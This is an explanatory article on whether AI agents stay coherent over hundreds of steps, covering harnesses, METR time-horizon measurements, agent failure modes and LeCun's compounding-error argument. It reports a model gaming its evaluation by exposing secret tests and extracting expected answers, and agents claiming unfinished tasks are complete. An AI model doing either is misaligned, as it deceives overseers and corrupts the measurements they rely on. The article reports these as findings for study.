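# Can language models stay coherent over hundreds of steps, and does in-context learning help?

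## Steps, coherence and learning from context

A large language model is a program that writes text one short fragment at a time. Developers now also run these models as agents, which take an action on a computer, get the result back as text, and then take another action. A small bug fix takes a handful of actions, and a large project takes perhaps hundreds or thousands. Throughout, the agent has to act in line with its goal, the facts it has found and the work it has already done. Researchers call this coherence.

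The other half concerns learning. A person who spends a week on a project usually gets better at it along the way. A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it has to get whatever it picks up on the job from the text in front of it, which is known as in-context learning. In March 2025, when METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed to rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, researchers disagreed over whether such models would stall at tasks of a few hours or whether learning from the context would carry them further. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

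### How a text generator becomes an agent

An autoregressive language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The software first turns the existing text into a list of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. From this list, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, with an adjustable amount of randomness, appends it to the list, and runs the model again. The model cannot erase a token, so if it has written something false, it can only add a correction later in the text.

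A model's context window is the amount of text it can condition on at one time. The window has to hold the output of a call as well as the input, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a language model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a command, but a separate program, called the harness, has to run it. The harness supplies the model's tools, manages its context and controls when it runs. It sends the model a prompt, executes any tool call in the output, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent is a language model run in such a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last.

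Sources define "agent" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face counts the harness as part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition in the literature. The strictest proposal is in *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026), which requires a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys instructions, such as a spending limit or an automatic check. The distinction matters because a system's success on a long task may be due to the model or to the software around it. *The Horizon Gap* lists measuring how much each contributes as an open problem.

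Long runs require managing the context. In Codex, each new prompt repeats the previous one in full and adds the latest tool call and its result, so the prompt grows with every action. Once it passes a threshold, the harness compacts the context by replacing older text with a summary so that the run can continue. The model then works from the summary instead of the original record.

### One short run, counted

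Anthropic's developer documentation describes a run with few enough steps to count by hand. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

| Call to the model | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Test output with three failures |
| 2 | Read auth.ts | The contents of the file |
| 2 | Read auth.test.ts, which holds the tests | The contents of the file |
| 3 | Edit auth.ts | The result of the edit |
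| 3 | Run the tests again | Test output with three passes |
| 4 | Submit, by writing a closing message | Nothing, because the loop ends |

That makes six actions, or five if only tool calls count. Tokens are a much smaller unit. The closing message in Anthropic's example has 45 characters, or about 13 tokens by the rule of thumb above, while one large file can add thousands.

Sources define a turn differently. In this documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the run has four turns. GitHub also counts each model call as a turn in its command-line agent. But Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, and Anthropic does the same in its glossary for Claude Code, the harness in the example. By that definition the entire run is a single turn, and Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A claim that an agent ran for "200 turns"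 could therefore describe runs of very different sizes.

A step is one unit of sequential work, such as a token, a tool call, a turn, a move in a puzzle or an action in a game, so a step count means little unless the unit is specified. Even the tool calls in this small run are not quite sequential. Claude requested the edit and the second test run in the same output, before seeing the edit's result, and the harness can execute the two file reads at the same time. Claude had only three chances to respond to new information.

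### Steps, tokens and human time

Researchers describe the length of a task in three main ways: the number of steps the agent has to take, the number of tokens the model has to read and write, and the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Human time is measured without observing the agent.

Steps, tokens and hours don't convert into each other at a fixed rate. The number of tokens per step varies enormously, since listing a directory returns a few words and a command with verbose output can return thousands of tokens. Chen and colleagues treat horizon, the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires, as independent of context length, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. The harness also affects how the two relate. If it summarises aggressively, an agent can work through a very long task within a short context, at some risk of losing information it later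 needs.

Steps also don't translate into hours. A programmer might spend an afternoon hunting for a fault and then change one line. An agent might find the same line after reading three files, or it might try forty changes first. Renaming a function in two hundred files takes at least two hundred actions with a tool that edits one file at a time, but only one with a search-and-replace command. Chen and colleagues call horizon a property of the task and of its environment, and the environment matters a good deal.

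Token counts are also a poor measure of how long a task would take a person. A program can print a log of many thousands of tokens that a person would skim for the last line, while a short proof may take an expert a day.

Another problem with human time is that it depends on who is timed. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people, including how skilled those people are, could shift its measurements by a factor of more than 1.25. METR also distinguishes isolated tasks from tasks that require prior knowledge of a codebase, which would presumably take a newcomer much longer than a long-standing member of the team.

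Comparing step counts across different kinds of work is risky even when the unit is the same. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) constructs families of tasks that require increasing numbers of steps, and argues that agents' behaviour on long tasks depends on the domain. If so, there may be no single number of steps at which agents start to fail in every domain.

### Four ways a long run fails

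*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts agents' mistakes into 88 categories. Four broader categories are enough for discussing coherence: wrong steps, repeated steps, early abandonment and loss of the goal.

A wrong step is an action that does not do what the situation calls for. The agent may run the right command with the wrong options, or perform the right kind of operation on the wrong file. Sometimes it states a correct intention and then does something else. In the run above, the model might have edited a different file with a similar name. It could have recovered from that mistake, because the next test run would have shown the same three failures. Wrong steps do more damage when no later result reveals them and the agent builds on them.

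Repetition is a failure when the agent retries a failed action without having changed anything that matters. Running the tests twice in the example was right because the second run came after an edit. An agent is in a loop when it keeps repeating a failed action, getting the same result and making no progress. (An agent's normal cycle is also called a loop.) *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark for long interactive tasks, uses the term "behavior stagnation" for agents that keep executing invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback.

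In early abandonment, the agent stops before the work is finished. It may say that it can't finish, or claim that a half-finished task is done. This can happen easily because the agent loop usually ends as soon as the model writes an output without a tool call, even if work remains. GitHub's agent has separate signals for when the loop has ended and when the model considers the task complete, but neither establishes that the task is complete. Macedo therefore wants the harness to check the actual state of the work with ordinary code instead of relying on the model's claim.

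Loss of the goal is the hardest of these failures to notice, because the agent keeps working, perhaps competently, but on something other than the task or in breach of a condition the user set at the start. Sometimes this happens because the harness compacted the conversation and the summary left out an instruction from the user's first message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users of this and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness supplies again. An instruction can also have no effect while it is still in the context window. *OdysseyArena* describes agents that gather the relevant information and then fail to retrieve it from a long interaction history. A larger window would postpone the summary, but it would not by itself fix this retrieval failure.

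Coherence means keeping actions consistent with the goal, the facts and the work already done *as the number of steps grows*. A wrong step counts against coherence if it conflicts with something the agent found out earlier, or if wrong steps become more frequent as the run gets longer. A wrong first action doesn't count, because the agent has no history to contradict. Repeating a failed action, stopping halfway and drifting from the goal are much closer to what people mean when they say a model has lost track of what it was doing. In practice, one of these four kinds of failure can lead to another. A wrong edit, for example, can lead to a string of identical test runs and then to a false report of success, all of which a pass-or-fail score records as one failure.

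### Learning without changing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that determine what it computes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so an agent has the same weights after its thousandth action as before its first.

A model with frozen weights can still get better at a task within a single prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, studied this ability, called in-context learning. In one of the paper's simpler tasks, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. If a prompt shows that "s.u!n" becomes "sun" and "r/a.in" becomes "rain", and then gives "c!lo.ud", a capable model continues with "cloud", even though the prompt never states the rule. Without the two examples, the same model may well do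 something else with "c!lo.ud".

In-context learning is improvement at a task caused by information in the context, with the weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns something new or recognises a pattern it met in training, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning without training* (2025) that the mechanism is still largely unknown. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines the term more broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. The broad sense suits agents better, because an agent's context holds few tidy demonstrations and many error messages. The boundary between learning from the context and just using a fact in it can be unclear. An agent that reads that three tests failed and then fixes the code is perhaps just using a fact, but one that discovers that a project's tests need an unusual setting, and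 applies it from then on, has become better at working on that project.

The main alternative to learning from context is fine-tuning, in which developers change a model's weights by training it further on examples of a specific task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This is slow, but the effect lasts across all later conversations and takes up no room in the context. Learning from context works immediately and needs far fewer examples. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100, as many as fit into its window of 2,048 tokens. But what a model learns this way is easily lost. A new session in Claude Code starts with an empty conversation, and compaction during a session can remove the text the model learned from.

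Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills during use and keeping them, either by updating the weights or through some other lasting store, such as a text file. Claude Code, for example, lets the model save notes about a project and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. A note helps only if it is correct, the harness loads it and the model then acts on it.

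### What thinking models add

A thinking model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning before it answers or acts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training software scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates its reasoning one token at a time, like any other text.

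A thinking model can reason between receiving a result and taking its next action. After the three failures in auth.ts, it can list possible causes, check them against the code it has read and discard a bad idea before editing the file. It can also identify in its written reasoning that it tried the same thing ten actions ago. In Codex, the harness includes this reasoning in the next request to the model, along with the tool call and its result, so a plan made at one action can still inform later ones.

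Thinking doesn't change the model's weights, and it uses up context. It also makes the number of tokens an even weaker guide to the number of steps. A thinking model may use thousands of tokens on a single edit, and it may need fewer actions overall because it has worked out by reasoning what another model would have found by trial and error. Claude Code users can adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, so the number of tokens per step can vary even for the same model on the same task.

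## METR's software tasks and the predicted plateau at hours

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

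METR does not count a series of short jobs as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The time horizon is therefore relevant to coherence, although METR did not design it to separate coherence from other skills.

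### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later edition of METR's March 2025 paper. The shortest 66 are single decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. A typical one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules the programmer has to infer from examples.

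METR timed the tasks with more than 800 attempts by people, most of them professionals with about five years of relevant experience. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, except for 21 of the HCAST tasks, whose times researchers estimated. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their ratings of the longest tasks are too short, because people often failed at those tasks and only successes count.

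The agents worked in a harness that let them run Python code and shell commands. Each agent attempted each task about eight times (METR's results page now gives six), and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half.

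The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a fifth as long. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the agent should succeed 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as its 50% horizon, or five hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Someone who needs the work done reliably would therefore have to give GPT-5 tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

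A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were mostly random slips during long runs, more tasks should have had mixed results. Success seems to depend a good deal on what the task requires, apart from its length.

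Kwa and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI thinking model from 2025.

### The prediction of a plateau

In the online discussion of the March 2025 paper, one reader doubted that the trend would continue to tasks of hours and days. The fitted curve rests on the assumption that length and difficulty are related in the same way at every time scale, but the reader thought long tasks might require different abilities. People learn as they go and come to know which parts of their situation stay constant, which makes planning ahead easier. Autoregressive models lack this kind of lasting memory and learning, so the reader expected them to struggle disproportionately with long tasks. Overcoming this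 would require new algorithms and might add three or four years.

One of the paper's authors replied that such a plateau was plausible because models were not yet coherent over hundreds of steps, counting a step as one generation plus one use of the Python tool. Citing METR's HCAST paper, the author said models completed tasks of one to two hours in only about ten actions. The author added that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than the older o1 on tasks of more than two hours, which could have been an early sign of a plateau or just noise.

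The author also had reasons to doubt a plateau. Current models could learn a lot in context, and it wasn't clear that this had limits. OpenAI's o1 got stuck repeating failed actions much less than GPT-4 had. The success curve had been steep for every model since at least GPT-3, yet the whole curve kept moving towards longer tasks. The author expected to find out within a year or two whether progress would stall at tasks of several hours.

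In March 2025, METR's successful runs contained little evidence for or against coherence over hundreds of actions, because a run that succeeds after ten actions doesn't show what the same model would do after two hundred. Ten actions for one to two hours of human work is 6 to 12 minutes of work per action. This is possible because an agent can write a whole program in one action, while a person would write a part, run it and correct it.

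This also complicates the author's proposed test. A horizon measured in human time can grow because the agent stays coherent for more actions or because it gets more done with each one. At the 2025 rate, a 12-hour task would take between 60 and 120 actions, but we have no reason to expect later models to keep that rate. METR says that agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, but it doesn't give the number of actions for any model.

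### How GPT-4 and o1 failed

The claim that o1 repeated itself less comes from a comparison of failed runs. Kwa and colleagues sampled 31 from GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and 32 from o1, read the transcripts, and gave each run exactly one label.

| Label | What the agent did | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made an unworkable plan, or picked tools that could not carry it out | 4 | 6 |
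| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | Made an error of calculation or logic at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Premature task abandonment | Gave up midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing the same thing without progress and tried no other approach | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of the failures (12 cases) to 6% (2 cases), and early abandonment rose from 26% (8 cases) to 50% (16 cases). The samples are small, but on a simple test that treats the runs as independent, a change as large as the fall in repetition would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons, and one as large as the rise in abandonment about once in 20. So the fall in repetition is probably real, and the rise in abandonment is less certain.

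The cause of the fall is less clear. o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the tasks it failed were harder on average, which Kwa and colleagues suggest may explain its higher rate of abandonment. The two models also used different harnesses. GPT-4 used a simple one that executed each command the model wrote. o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback, so METR gave it a more elaborate harness called Triframe. In Triframe, o1 wrote a plan and then proposed six commands, three based on the plan and three without it. It scored each command twice, and the harness executed the one with the best average.

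To diversify the model's ideas, METR included the three commands that ignore the plan. This procedure might well break up a loop by itself, because at every action it shows the model alternatives that don't depend on its current approach. The harness may therefore account for some of the sixfold drop. METR would have had to run both models in both harnesses to find out how much.

The table also describes only the runs that failed, and doesn't give the rate of repetition per action. A run that ends early leaves less time to get stuck, so if o1 gave up on tasks that GPT-4 would have kept attempting, it would have repeated itself less without being any better at long runs. The evidence supports the claim that o1 was less likely to fail by repeating itself, but doesn't show that it could stay coherent for hundreds of actions.

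### Learning from errors and learning a project

Individual transcripts help show what changed. In one task, a version of GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file, tried many times to fix the resulting error, and gave up. In another run of the task, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, then duplicated methods while trying to repair the file piece by piece. After several failures, it rewrote the whole file, which worked. The model used information about its own failures that was available only in its context, which is at least close to in-context learning, although one transcript can't separate this from better general programming ability.

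Both models had clear error messages to work from. Without such feedback or an easy way to check an answer, all the agents struggled to tell whether their solution was correct. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden function and had to be sparing with its queries.

The agents also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, the instructions gave the location of the documentation, but the agents typically guessed at the commands and read the documentation only after an error. In a security exercise with a file in an unknown encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and no agent ran the standard command that identifies the encoding.

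Learning a project over weeks or months is more demanding, and METR's tasks mostly avoid it by requiring little background knowledge. A small experiment suggests how much time such knowledge can save. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real issues from METR's internal code repository. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 93, and three AI models didn't fully solve it in any of about 30 attempts.

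The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so METR's hours are best read as the time a newcomer to the codebase would need. A person who spends a month on one codebase moves from the contractor's speed towards the maintainer's, but self-contained tasks barely test whether an agent can do the same. The reader in March 2025 thought autoregressive models lacked this ability, so rising horizons on METR's suite address only part of that objection.

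### A fixed horizon or an accelerating one

The reader compared the objection to a pessimistic argument by Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion. The essayist Gwern Branwen blamed the models' frozen weights. On this view, a model's horizon is fixed until developers train it further, whereas people often get better at a task the longer they work on it.

But a fixed horizon for each model doesn't imply a plateau for the field. The trend can continue without any single model improving while it works, as long as each new round of training extends the horizon by a similar factor. The objection then depends on whether training can keep doing so. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth may have sped up since 2024, possibly because developers had used reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in sequence. They allowed that this might be a one-time boost, after which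 growth would slow.

A related worry was that staying coherent for longer would take too much computation. In a standard language model, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the context length. Staying coherent for ten times as long would then seem to need ten times the context and a hundred times the computation. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, replied that people don't need ten times as much memory for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, so this can't be a hard limit on all systems. He granted that overcoming it might require a new architecture. His reply shows that long coherence is possible for some kind of mind, but it is weak evidence about current models.

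Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued the opposite, that horizons would eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI could reliably do tasks that take professionals ten years, he found it hard to believe that it would need four more doublings to do tasks that take them 160 years. He reasoned that when an AI can do tasks only up to some length, it must lack some skill that longer tasks require. Going from one-year to ten-year projects presumably requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks.

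Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.67. The series adds up to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in less than six years. If every doubling took 7 months instead, the horizon would double ten times in the same period, growing about a thousandfold.

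Kwa and colleagues accept a version of this argument. If an AI could do every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, its horizon at that rate would be infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. Kwa explained in the discussion that they didn't base a forecast on this because the result would depend heavily on a guess about how quickly the doubling time shrinks.

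The main reply to Kokotajlo was about what counts as a ten-year task. METR counts only successful human attempts when it measures how long a task takes. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but almost any other mathematician would have failed in that time, so calling the proof a seven-year task would be misleading. If a horizon measures what an AI can do at all, rather than how it compares with people, it could grow steadily forever without becoming infinite. Kokotajlo conceded that the exchange had made him less confident in the argument from definitions, and he put more weight on the argument about skills. Others objected to that argument too, saying that models usually have skills to varying degrees.

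The early data didn't fit his curve especially well. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. But growth did speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or about a factor of ten a year. That fits either continuous acceleration or a single change to a faster steady rate. METR finds that an exponential fits the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It also finds no sign of the slowdown that would precede a plateau, though it warns that a curve that later levels off also looks exponential early on.

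### What happened to the horizons

In the first edition of their METR study, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Eleven months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026), and METR's David Rein warned at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

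The noise affects the estimate of the exact growth rate more than it affects the test of the predicted plateau. Going from 50 minutes to 12 hours in eleven months means doubling about every three months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the doubling time was a little over four months, well below the original seven. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its task suite between the two measurements, but that change would hardly make a plateau look like a sixfold increase.

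Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its page in May 2026, reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and it has too few that a model this strong usually fails. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

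| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | within the range of the suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | within the range of the suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at the edge of the suite |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to more than 270 hours | METR considers no value reliable |

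METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously run in the same harness. In some runs, the model hid code in intermediate submissions that exposed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted the source code containing the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. An agent that finds the expected answer skips the long sequence of work the task was meant to require, so counting such a run as a success would provide very little evidence about coherence.

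The predicted stall at a few hours did not occur on METR's tasks. But the reader had predicted a stall at hours or days, and the tasks are too short to rule out one at days, since the longest take about 30 hours, which is less than four working days. The results also don't show that learning from context caused the growth, because each model in the table came out of new training and METR didn't test what any of them could do with less information from its own run.

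### Whether an hour is always worth the same

There is also a question about what the horizons mean. METR plots them on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase covers the same distance on the chart wherever it happens. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether tenfold increases are equally hard for the agents. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they fitted the following relationship between human time and success:

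log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the model's ability, and f converts the human time for a task into its difficulty for an AI. In METR's method, f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier, and used the same f for every model. Both of their versions predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used.

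The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people 20 minutes are barely harder for these models than tasks that take 3 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the apparent progress in those years may have come from crossing a range where longer tasks were only slightly harder. The later growth took place outside that range, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet already past 30 minutes. The old and new methods also give nearly the same success curves for the strongest models. If anything, this strengthens the evidence against a plateau at a few hours, because models kept improving where longer tasks were harder.

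Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescaled it to fit, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn against assuming that the relationship between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off there, so that a modest improvement in ability would raise horizons sharply, or it might rise steeply, so that horizons would seem to stall. A future plateau in METR's horizons therefore wouldn't be enough to show that models lose coherence at that length.

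### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. Software can score all of them automatically, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and few tasks punish a single mistake. This tolerance for mistakes matters for coherence because an agent can usually undo an earlier error. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no plateau specific to the messier tasks. Even these were scored automatically, so the comparison covers only a limited part of the messiness of ordinary work.

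Since the summer of 2026, METR has relied more on small sets of difficult tasks. METR (2026) used five for Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

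The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did considerably worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

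Poor judgement and poor coherence are different weaknesses. A model could keep track of everything it has done over a long project and still design an evaluation that nobody wants, and scoring an argument may take only a few steps. Newsroom America says reinforcement learning is the likely reason for the gap, since developers can apply it easily where software can check the answer, as in coding and maths, but less easily where success is vague or slow to confirm. If that is right, agents may struggle with open-ended work more because they rarely find out whether they are doing it well than because the work is long.

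Another METR study from the same month measured the general pace of progress at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with a broad stall in capabilities, but the index doesn't measure the length of tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the study's wider conclusions.

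## The argument that errors compound at every step

The commenter who predicted a plateau in March 2025 thought that language models lacked lasting memory and learning. An older argument is that models are likely to fail at long tasks even if the chance of error at each step is small, because errors compound. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in 2023 in slides for a debate and in a Twitter thread, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces. He repeated it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

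### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictures all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, in which the correct answers form a small part. Let e be the chance that a token takes the model out of that part. If e is the same for every token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, the model gets a 100-token answer right 37% of the time, a 300-token answer 5% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. In the thread, LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but said it can't eliminate the problem. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He favours a redesign in which the system searches for a good answer in an abstract form before turning it into text.

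The formula assumes that the model can't repair errors and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). If mistakes cluster, the average error rate is a poor guide to how many long answers are correct. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong overall, but all the mistakes fall in one answer out of ten. Then 90% of answers are flawless, even at 300 tokens, where the formula gives 5%.

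LeCun's definition of e includes only mistakes that the model can't repair later. A token leaves the tree of correct answers only if nothing the model writes afterwards can make the answer correct. If the model makes a slip and then corrects it, the answer as a whole may still be correct, in which case the slip never left the tree. This makes e harder to measure than the rate of visible mistakes, and e may be much smaller.

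### From step accuracy to a horizon

The same formula shows how many steps a model can take at a given success rate. Let p be the step accuracy, 1 − e, and let s be the success rate the user wants. The horizon H is the number of steps at which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
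| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step is easy to miss in a short test. The higher accuracy raises the success rate from 90% to 99% over ten steps, but from 5% to 74% over 300 steps. A modest improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden gain in coherence.

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If METR's horizons followed this formula, a doubling every seven months would mean that developers halved the error rate every seven months. The formula does not produce a plateau at hundreds of steps. Horizons would stall only if developers could no longer reduce the error rate by the same proportion.

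Step accuracy also depends on what counts as a step. METR's tasks of one to two hours took models only about ten actions, and an agent that succeeds at half of all ten-action tasks is 93% accurate per action. If it writes 5,000 tokens in those ten actions, it is 99.986% accurate per token. Using a per-action error rate in a per-token formula therefore gives a horizon that is far too short.

### What repair changes

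Agents can often undo their mistakes, for example by reverting an edit after a test fails. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its actions but catches and undoes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its actions leave a lasting error. Its chance of success over 300 actions is then 0.999^300, or about 74%. Without repair, that chance would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Repair takes extra actions, but usually too few to cancel the benefit. This agent would catch about three errors in 300 actions. If each repair took ten more actions, the run would grow to about 330 actions and the chance of success would fall to about 72%.

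An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Its chance of success still falls exponentially, though ten times more slowly, and is back to about 5% after 3,000 actions. It would escape the exponential decline only if it kept getting new chances to fix the errors it missed at first.

### The dispute on LessWrong

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes and answers a fuller version of LeCun's argument, in which Razied, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, explained why one error might lead to more. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates a long answer, it has to continue its own text. While commenting on a chess game, it may write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover. It treats the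 false statement as true, and its later moves stop making sense.

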